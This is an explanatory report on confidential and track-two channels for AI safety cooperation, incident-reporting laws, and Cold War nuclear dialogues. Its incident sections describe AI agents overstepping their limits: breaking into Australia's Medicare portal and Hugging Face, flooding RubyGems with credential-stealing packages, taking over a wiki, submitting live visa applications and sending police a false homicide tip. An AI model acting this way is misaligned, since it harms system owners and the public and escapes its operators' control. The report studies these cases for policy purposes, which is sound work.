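# Track-two and confidential channels for AI safety cooperation between developers and governments

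## What unofficial and confidential channels are

Unofficial and confidential channels let people talk when they cannot easily do so in public or through their governments. Universities, research institutes and mediation groups host many of these talks, usually behind closed doors, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change. Since 2019, some hosts have also covered artificial intelligence, including the accidents and misuse that might result from the most capable general-purpose models. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. They often know more than any government ministry about how their own systems fail, so talks on AI safety need to include them.

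In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither government can pass on a warning it has not received from a company. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from their talks includes this agreement.

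### Four kinds of channel

Track one consists of official talks between people who can commit their governments. American and Chinese delegations met on this track to discuss AI in Switzerland in 2024, a year after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese side treated American concern about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. The two governments still agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

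Track-two talks are unofficial discussions between private individuals, often former officials and experts, who cannot commit a government. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. She says in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that the talks are appealing because people speak more candidly about sensitive matters and feel no pressure to reach a consensus that would become public. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that track two can gain time and prepare for official engagement, but that it needs some support from both governments and cannot make up for a lack of leadership.

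In track one-and-a-half, a private body hosts the talks and serving officials take part, usually in a personal capacity. The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which the American scholar and former official Susan Shirk founded, has brought together participants from China, Japan, Russia, the two Koreas and the United States since 1993. It fits this category because officials from foreign and defence ministries have taken part alongside academics, though accounts of the field often list it under track two. The "personal capacity" is partly a fiction, since everyone in the room knows where the officials work, but it lets them try out ideas that their ministries can disown.

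A back channel is a secret line of communication between decision makers or their trusted agents that bypasses the normal official route. In 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, arranged his first visit to Beijing through messages that Pakistan's president relayed, and kept the State Department largely out of the exchange. People who use a back channel have the authority to speak for their side, even if few others know about the talks, while track-two participants lack that authority however well connected they are.

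Practitioners and journalists often blur this last distinction. KPBS reports that governments sometimes use track two talks "as back channels", and cites Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council. Direct talks between the US and Chinese militaries had stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Beran says her side used track two dialogues to test ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics, then returned to formal track one channels to negotiate. Anyone who misses the distinction may mistake a scholar's speculation for an offer, or the reverse.

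### Where the terms come from

The term "track two" goes back to "Foreign Policy According to Freud", a 1981 article in the magazine *Foreign Policy* by the psychiatrist William Davidson and Joseph Montville, then an official at the US State Department. In *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006), Montville recalls that they defined it as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and optimistically assumed that appeals to goodwill and reasonableness can resolve or ease a conflict. Most of the 1981 article dealt with the psychology of violent conflict.

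Montville defined track two more fully in a 1987 essay. It is meant to help leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without the demands of formal negotiation, but he insisted that it is no substitute for official relations. He also gave it the wider task of preparing public opinion, so that leaders can take risks for peace more safely, and added economic cooperation as a third element. His best-known example is the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. They began with an unofficial initiative by a Norwegian scholar and ended as full official diplomacy, so a single process can move from one track to another.

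Private talks on AI mainly take up the first of these tasks. Montville had in mind peoples with long memories of injury, whereas a dispute about a frontier model depends partly on technical facts that only one company can see. His concern with mistrust applies better to AI. Beran says that both sides fear chokepoints and being held back, which makes AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss.

### Host, sponsor and transfer

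The host convenes the talks, invites the participants and keeps the record. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that has worked on policy exchanges since 1972, is one example, and universities often host talks too. The sponsor pays for the talks or lends them authority. One organisation may do both, but a foundation, a ministry or a frontier developer can also fund a meeting that another organisation convenes. The distinction matters when the talks concern the sponsor's own conduct, because the other participants will want to know whether the money has shaped the agenda or the guest list.

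Many hosts work under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who attended. Scholars of unofficial diplomacy use the term "transfer" for the passage of ideas, drafts or contacts from unofficial talks into official decisions or public debate. According to Montville, Shirk was studying several forms of transfer in 2006. Unofficial talks may change how officials see the other side, build contacts that prove useful in a crisis, introduce new policy ideas into official discussions, or lead to permanent institutions that take over the work of the dialogue.

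Beran's account of the military talks gives an inside view of how an official carried ideas from unofficial talks into government. Other claims are harder to check. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in track two talks on military AI, told KPBS that the nuclear agreement of 2024 was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at that level. As a participant, he was well placed to see the dialogue but also has reasons to think well of it. The Los Angeles Times account of the same agreement focuses on leaders and official delegations. Both accounts may be right, but neither shows what the two governments would have done without the unofficial talks.

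### The bodies that recur

Besides the developers, a few public bodies appear repeatedly. One is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before release. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 its parent within the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) describes it as the federal entity responsible for evaluating frontier models. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press' *Staff at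 U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers expect this closer connection to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It also means that awkward information a developer shares in confidence with technical evaluators may reach political staff.

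China has no single equivalent. The Shanghai AI Laboratory researches model safety and trains its own models. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy takes part in dialogues with foreign think tanks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that appeared in 2025, presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Many of these organisations depend on the state for money or for permission to hold such meetings, so the line between private expert and official tends to be less clear than among Western participants.

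### Three relationships

A developer and its own government already have official channels, and the government can use the law to require answers. Candour is difficult in these channels because an official who learns of a fault may also have the power to punish it. In the United States, much of the federal arrangement has been voluntary. Leading companies agreed under Biden to share details of their models with the new institute, and in September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor the result. A private meeting between a company's engineers and government evaluators can help each side understand the other, provided that it does not replace a legally required report.

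Developers often have no established way to communicate with foreign experts or officials. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a case in which Australia said that an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had breached a government health data portal. Australian officials had an obvious interest in an explanation, and the people best able to give one worked for a company in San Francisco. Such a company has no diplomatic standing, and its own government may object to what it shares. The rivalry between the US and China makes contact between those countries even more difficult. When American AI companies called in September 2026 for a global agreement to slow the most advanced AI development, the proposal was poorly received in China, KPBS reports. A host whom both sides trust can help most in these situations, through track two talks or, if officials attend,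 track one-and-a-half talks.

Two governments need an official channel to warn each other, but they depend on what developers tell them. Paul Triolo, who advises on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expects this to require dedicated technical staff. Information can get lost or softened as it passes from company to ministry and then abroad. Unofficial experts cannot send the alert, but they can discuss in advance what words such as "serious" should mean.

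### Incidents and misuse

A frontier AI incident is an event in which a frontier model, or the people running it, causes or nearly causes serious harm without anyone intending it. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model by a person, group or state to do harm, such as breaking into a computer network or developing a biological weapon. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution drew a similar distinction for VOA between accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The definition of an incident here is wider than her first category because it also covers models that customers already use.

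This division depends on human intent, so the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing counts as an incident, even though it looked like an attack to its target. Experts differ more over how severe an incident must be. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is less severe, such as an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both are forecasts about an arrangement that is still being developed, and many cases fall between them. For example, the Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Whether that "nearly" caused serious harm depends on what the police might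 have done with the tip.

In the first hours after an intrusion, the victim may be unable to tell an accident from misuse, but the two call for different conversations. After an accident, engineers can explain the fault and others can check their own systems for it. Misuse has a culprit, who may have ties to one of the participating governments. After the Shenzhen meeting, for instance, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese participant could hardly treat that as a neutral technical topic.

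### Why the parties keep silent

A developer that publicly describes an accident may provide evidence to plaintiffs and regulators. It may also lose customers, even if its own staff found and fixed the fault, and a developer that looks hard for faults will have more to disclose. Rivals may learn from the account how the developer builds or tests its systems, or use the admission in their sales pitches.

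Governments have their own reasons for confidentiality. Publishing what they know about an attack may reveal how they learned it, and a precise description of a weakness can help the next attacker before others have fixed it. Admitting that a foreign company's agent entered a public database is also embarrassing, though Australia did so. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees the US administration framing model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy. Outside experts face similar pressures on a smaller scale. If they repeat what they heard in a closed meeting, they may not be invited again, and in a tense period just attending the meeting can make them suspect at home.

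Triolo told VOA that an incident channel between the two governments would last only if it protected sensitive information well. Toh raised the opposite concern, telling the Associated Press that decisions that affect the public this much need a public explanation. A confidential meeting can protect sensitive information, but it doesn't address Toh's concern unless somebody later tells the public what the participants learned.

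## Choosing between a private dialogue and other ways to report an incident

A developer that learns that one of its models has caused harm, or nearly has, may be legally required to report it to a regulator. The developer can also brief a government testing body voluntarily, warn other developers, publish an account, or discuss the case in a private dialogue. It can use several of these channels for the same incident. Aviation has another option that frontier AI lacks, a neutral body that collects reports in confidence and removes the names before sharing them.

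| Option | Speed | Who learns what | Legal force | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report required by law | From 24 hours to 15 days under US state laws; "without undue delay" in the EU | A regulator, often from a short description | Binding, with fines in some states | Little, though an EU report is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| Voluntary report to a government testing body | Same day, if the developer knows whom to call | Government specialists, in as much detail as the developer chooses | None | Whatever the two sides agree |
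| Exchange among companies | No published deadline | Engineers at the member companies, but not victims or the public | Voluntary agreement that limits how members use the information | Limits on use, with safeguards for trade secrets |
| Neutral collector, as in aviation | Days to file a report, longer to find patterns | The collector learns everything; industry and public get a version without names | Voluntary to file, but the regulator must respect the limits on use | Strong: no names, and a waiver of some penalties |
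| Public disclosure | Hours to months, as the developer decides | Everyone, but only what the developer publishes | None beyond the developer's own policy | None |
| Private dialogue | Weeks to convene a new one, perhaps a day to call people who already know each other | Invited participants, possibly in great depth | None | The host's rules and the participants' discretion |

### Duties to report

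In November 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 both required frontier developers to report incidents. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

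The difficulty is in deciding which incidents are "serious". The Act applies the word to events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, lawmakers wrote this list for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. "Property" also appears to mean physical objects, so a literal reading leaves out many computer break-ins. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches but are not binding on companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the reporting duty extends to models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but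 did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

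Few incidents qualify, however. The Institute for Law & AI points out that loss of control over a model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) count only if they cause death or injury. The category for catastrophic risks starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which a developer can rarely judge with confidence. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the threshold. Even when an incident qualifies, the report need contain only a few facts and a "short and plain" description, and the state has no authority to pass it to other developers whose models may have the same fault.

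California may lower its threshold for reporting incidents. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes, including wider reporting of "loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recitals of his order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), also mention a new law under which the state will certify independent organisations to review models for safety risks. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on 18 November.

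New York and Illinois laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 set deadlines for reporting incidents. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois will also allow 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Many of the Illinois obligations start only in 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

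No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo by Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the researcher Simon Hedlin. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it does not mention notifying regulators or set deadlines. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's bill would give developers seven days to report to the Department of Commerce and let them complete the report later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill has stalled in Congress.

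### Voluntary reports to government

The Trump administration has begun to build a voluntary route instead. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The task force is not a regulator, so it has little power to enforce disclosure.

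Three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices at about the same time. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. They also cover near misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Both definitions are much broader than California's.

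Anthropic had already shown how such a report might work. It told the US government that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after the practice copy of the form failed to load. The department processed none of them. No state law would obviously have required Anthropic to report this, but it still told officials about a failure that could be more harmful on another website.

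CAISI, the American testing body, would be a natural recipient for such technical reports, but its independence is in doubt. The Associated Press reports that its staff now report informally to a White House office, and that some critics fear political appointees could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. In April 2026 the centre hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its evaluations. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, which is more than the AP's figure but only about a sixth of the British institute's. None of this shows that anyone has changed a finding, but such doubts may discourage developers from confiding in the centre. The public also cannot see what it does with their reports.

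### Exchange among companies

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with each other. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" that get a model to ignore its safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously. Before the agreement, the Forum had already helped alert researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

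The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists permitted uses such as testing models, repairing safeguards and planning for incidents, all limited to safety and security purposes. Without this limit, rivals could use a company's description of a weakness to develop their own products. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other.

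In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* has since reported that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and have used them to improve their systems. Members have also developed shared material for testing how models respond to dangerous requests about biology and cybersecurity. This is the Forum's account of its own work, and it does not give the number of exchanges or describe a case that an outsider could check.

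The Forum's membership also limits the exchange. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies and was still exploring what it might share with governments. The exchange can help one developer avoid another's mistake, but the owner of a website hacked by an agent does not learn of the intrusion through it.

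### A neutral collector: the aviation example

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such close calls. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, largely with FAA money.

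A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a description of what happened, with a name and contact details on a separate strip. Experienced analysts read the report for hazards that need an urgent warning, and may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip as proof of filing. It removes names, employers and other identifying details, destroys the original, and adds the remaining account to a public database. If the report reveals a danger at a particular airport or in a type of aircraft, NASA alerts the people who can fix it.

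Reporters get two kinds of protection. Under section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations, the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement action. It can still learn of a violation in some other way, but under its Advisory Circular 00-46 it will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence if the following conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified;
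- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports about them, with the names still attached, to the responsible authorities. The system therefore supplements accident investigation.

AI incident reporting could adopt the same separation between the body that receives reports of mistakes and the body that punishes them, the same attention to close calls, and the ten-day limit, which gives people a reason to report early. GovAI recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect those who report promptly and candidly from some of the consequences. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that regulation should shield companies from liability arising from taking part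 in a reporting scheme.

Removing names would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. Any of thousands of pilots could have filed a report about a faulty approach, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an engineer at one of them might recognise another's testing methods from a few technical details. Pilots mainly want to keep their licences, which the FAA can promise, whereas developers fear lawsuits, lost customers and foreign prosecutors, and no single agency can protect them from all of these. Where developers have no federal duty, the federal government also has no penalty to waive in exchange for a report.

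The aviation rule's exclusion of crimes would cause more trouble. An agent that enters a computer system without permission may break the law even if nobody at the company intended it to. An AI scheme that copied the rule exactly might turn away some of the incidents that other developers could learn the most from. Its designers would need to distinguish what the model did from what the people running it intended, and legislatures would probably have to approve the result.

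### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (the morning of 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The government called the impact low.

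According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November show how slowly the government learned of the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September.

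Up to 54 days therefore passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. No reporting channel could have shortened the first period, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found the breach in a review of its agents' past activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Earlier monitoring might have caught it. Anthropic was also slow to notice the false homicide tip that one of its models sent to Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that the company detected it only in late September. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would address the delay in detection.

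A legal deadline would have shortened the second period the most. Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, and a 15-day rule by 27 August. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished analysis produce unreliable reports, but a company can send a brief warning first and the analysis later, as Moran's bill would allow.

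The existing laws would still not have given Australia a prompt warning. The breach injured nobody, so California's definition would almost certainly not have covered it, and a report to California would not have gone to the Australian government. OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office. Australia needed a rule requiring the developer to warn the owner of the affected system directly. The Australian government plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and could include such a rule.

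A voluntary call to Australia's AI Safety Institute would have been the quickest option in August. A standing dialogue between OpenAI and Australian officials might have made that call more likely, because each side would have known whom to contact. It could also have saved time in September. Australia's signals intelligence agency contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, and the next day it helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for 22 September. But a lack of contacts explains only part of the delay, because OpenAI could have asked its Australian team to find the right official a month earlier.

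### Do private talks let companies avoid accountability?

Critics of private talks can point to how companies have acted when disclosure was voluntary. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including the one at RubyGems, only after others had reported them publicly, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this did not amount to a security incident. A company in that position could brief a few sympathetic experts in private and later claim that it had been open about the problem, and confidentiality would prevent the experts from contradicting it.

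Officials may also want to keep an incident quiet, so their presence in a private meeting does not guarantee that the public will learn about it. On 18 September a security official at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the Medicare breach "without mutual agreement". The prime minister announced the breach soon afterwards.

Defenders reply that reporting and candid discussion serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if joining a discussion can trigger a legal duty to report. It recommends formal reports for defined, serious events and voluntary exchange for near misses and early warnings. The Forum's members have an interest in narrow reporting duties, but experience in aviation supports part of the argument. Pilots tell NASA about mistakes that the FAA might otherwise never hear of, and investigators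 still examine every serious accident.

This reply is convincing only where reporting duties exist. In aviation, confidential reporting operates alongside a regulator with real powers, but in the United States a private dialogue could easily become the only place where an AI developer explains a serious incident. Public disclosure partly addresses this problem. OpenAI adopted a framework for publishing cases of unintended model behaviour in September 2026, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that its first six reports included one from October 2025. But OpenAI's senior staff decide which cases to investigate further, and no industry-wide standard requires its competitors to publish anything.

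A host can reduce the risk with a rule that the talks never delay or replace a report. Before discussing an incident, the developer would confirm that it has told the owners of any affected systems and filed every report the law requires. The host cannot fully verify this, but a developer that made a false statement would lose the trust of the other participants.

### When a private dialogue is the right tool

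A private dialogue is too slow when someone outside it could limit the harm by acting now. If an attack is still under way, or a website still has the flaw that an agent used, the developer should contact the owner and the responsible authority directly. If the harm crosses borders, a direct line between governments may be needed, such as the one the United States and China are setting up. A developer also should not wait for a meeting when it has a legal deadline to meet.

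The dialogue becomes useful once the urgent warnings have gone out, when engineers and officials can examine how the failure happened, including details too sensitive to publish and too long for a form. It also suits near misses that fall below every legal threshold, and talks with foreign officials who have no right to demand answers. Some of its most useful work happens before any incident, when participants can agree on what counts as urgent and exchange phone numbers for people who will answer at night.

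## What unofficial talks on nuclear arms achieved

Scientists and private organisations in the United States and the Soviet Union held unofficial talks on nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War. Four of these efforts are especially well known: the Pugwash conferences, the Dartmouth Conference, the meetings between the two countries' science academies, and a 1986 agreement to place American seismic stations near a Soviet test site. Americans and Chinese have held similar talks on nuclear security since 2018. All these efforts touched on matters that governments guarded closely, much as talks on frontier AI touch on matters that companies guard.

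### Pugwash and its patron

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with far more force than expected and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, killing one of the crew. The next year the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto asking scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Albert Einstein and nine others had also signed it. Twenty-two scientists met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada. Seven came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union, according to the Nobel Prize website's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*.

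They met in Pugwash because Cyrus Eaton, a steel and railway magnate, owned a lodge there. Within days of the manifesto, Eaton had offered to pay for the conference if they held it at the lodge. The historian Carola Sachse (2020) describes in *Patronage Impossible* how Russell turned down both this offer and a similar one from the shipowner Aristotle Onassis, who wanted the meeting in Monte Carlo. The organisers planned to meet in New Delhi instead, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain and they went back to Eaton. A committee of scientists ran the conferences from then on, with the physicist Joseph Rotblat as secretary.

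Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences and part of the third. He also lent the scientists his office. His assistant Betty Royon and her staff typed up each day's proceedings overnight, processing nearly 1,000 pages at the second conference alone. The fourth conference, at Baden in Austria, had neither his money nor his staff. Rotblat judged it less effective than the earlier ones, probably for lack of proper organisation.

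Eaton also wanted better relations with Moscow and said so publicly whenever he could. On American television in 1958 he compared US surveillance agencies with the Gestapo. He corresponded with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and after a friendly reply he issued a press statement discussing the second conference, although the committee had decided to publish no documents from it. In 1959 he asked the committee to endorse Khrushchev's call for universal disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, the leading American organiser, refused because the conferences could bring both sides together only by supporting neither. In July 1960 Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize at a ceremony in Pugwash.

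Eaton did not get control of the agenda, but his reputation harmed the conferences in the United States. The Ford Foundation declined to fund them, partly because it found them too political, and American scientists feared that attending would damage their careers. In September 1960 a news agency quoted Eaton as saying that "his" conference would meet next in Moscow. The three American members of the committee wrote to the press that he had never decided the content of the conferences and would attend future ones only as a guest. Their Soviet colleague Aleksandr Topchiev thought they were exaggerating the problem and said there would have been no conferences without Eaton, which Sachse thinks is right.

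### Who could speak freely

The participants came as individuals, but the Soviet scientists needed permission from their political leaders to attend. Vladimir Pavlichenko, a translator who worked for the KGB, sat in on their meetings and influenced what they could say. A Soviet scientist who wanted to talk privately with a trusted Western colleague might take him for a walk. While planning the Moscow conference of 1960, the committee agreed that Pavlichenko should take over the secretarial role of Royon, the sponsor's assistant.

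Other governments interfered too. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) introduces national studies which found that China and Czechoslovakia vetted their scientists, instructed them and questioned them afterwards. The British Foreign Office at first suspected the conferences of being a communist front, but once it saw their value, it tried to influence who went in 1962 and what they said. American scientists could speak more freely but had more to fear from publicity at home. Several withdrew from the Moscow conference during the 1960 presidential campaign, and Rotblat had to postpone it until after the election.

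The Pugwash organisers described their smaller meetings as "private but not secret". They kept journalists out but sent the proceedings to heads of state and to everyone who had attended a Pugwash conference. A government could therefore read what the scientists had discussed, whereas under the Chatham House Rule it would have to rely on what a participant chose to pass on. The physicist Leo Szilard, in *The First Pugwash*, drafted in August 1957, particularly valued the informal conversations, in which a man could respond with a frown or a smile without having to say anything.

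### Sealed recorders and the 1963 test ban

A ban on nuclear tests requires a way to detect cheating. Seismometers can pick up an underground explosion from far away, but in the early 1960s experts often could not tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded such inspections as a cover for spying.

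Three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a partial solution at a Pugwash conference in 1962. The Federation of American Scientists explained the plan in its March 1963 newsletter. Unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment, or "black boxes", would stand in the main earthquake zones, and an international body or the other side would control the equipment and collect the recordings. Better recordings would leave fewer unexplained tremors, so fewer inspectors would have to visit.

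The proposal reached both governments within months. The Soviet Union came to favour it as a way out of the deadlock. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told parliament that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified tremors but would not remove the need for verification. The United States would consider them only as a supplement to inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States lowered its demand from between 10 and 12 to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, but neither side would move further.

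In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Pugwash's detailed technical proposal for black boxes to detect underground tests had reached official negotiations very quickly. But the negotiators reached agreement by allowing underground tests to continue, so the treaty did not need the boxes.

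Pugwash may have contributed more through personal contacts. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended the Moscow conference shortly after John F. Kennedy won the 1960 election, and then became Kennedy's science adviser. At Moscow and later conferences he got to know Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at official talks on detecting nuclear tests. Sachse concludes that such contacts helped the effort for a test ban survive the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

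The historian Paul Rubinson, whose work Sachse cites, is much more critical. He argues that scientists on both sides, including those at Pugwash, helped preserve the logic of nuclear deterrence and made a complete test ban impossible. In his view, the scientists used their influence partly to make the arms race more acceptable. Both accounts could be true, since people who win the trust of governments may also start to share those governments' assumptions.

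### Missile defences and the limits of the archives

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's missiles. American scientists had argued at Pugwash in the 1960s that such defences would make both countries less safe, because if one side built them, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. Soviet officials found this hard to accept because a defensive weapon seemed obviously better than an offensive one. As late as 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when President Johnson and his defence secretary put it to him at a summit.

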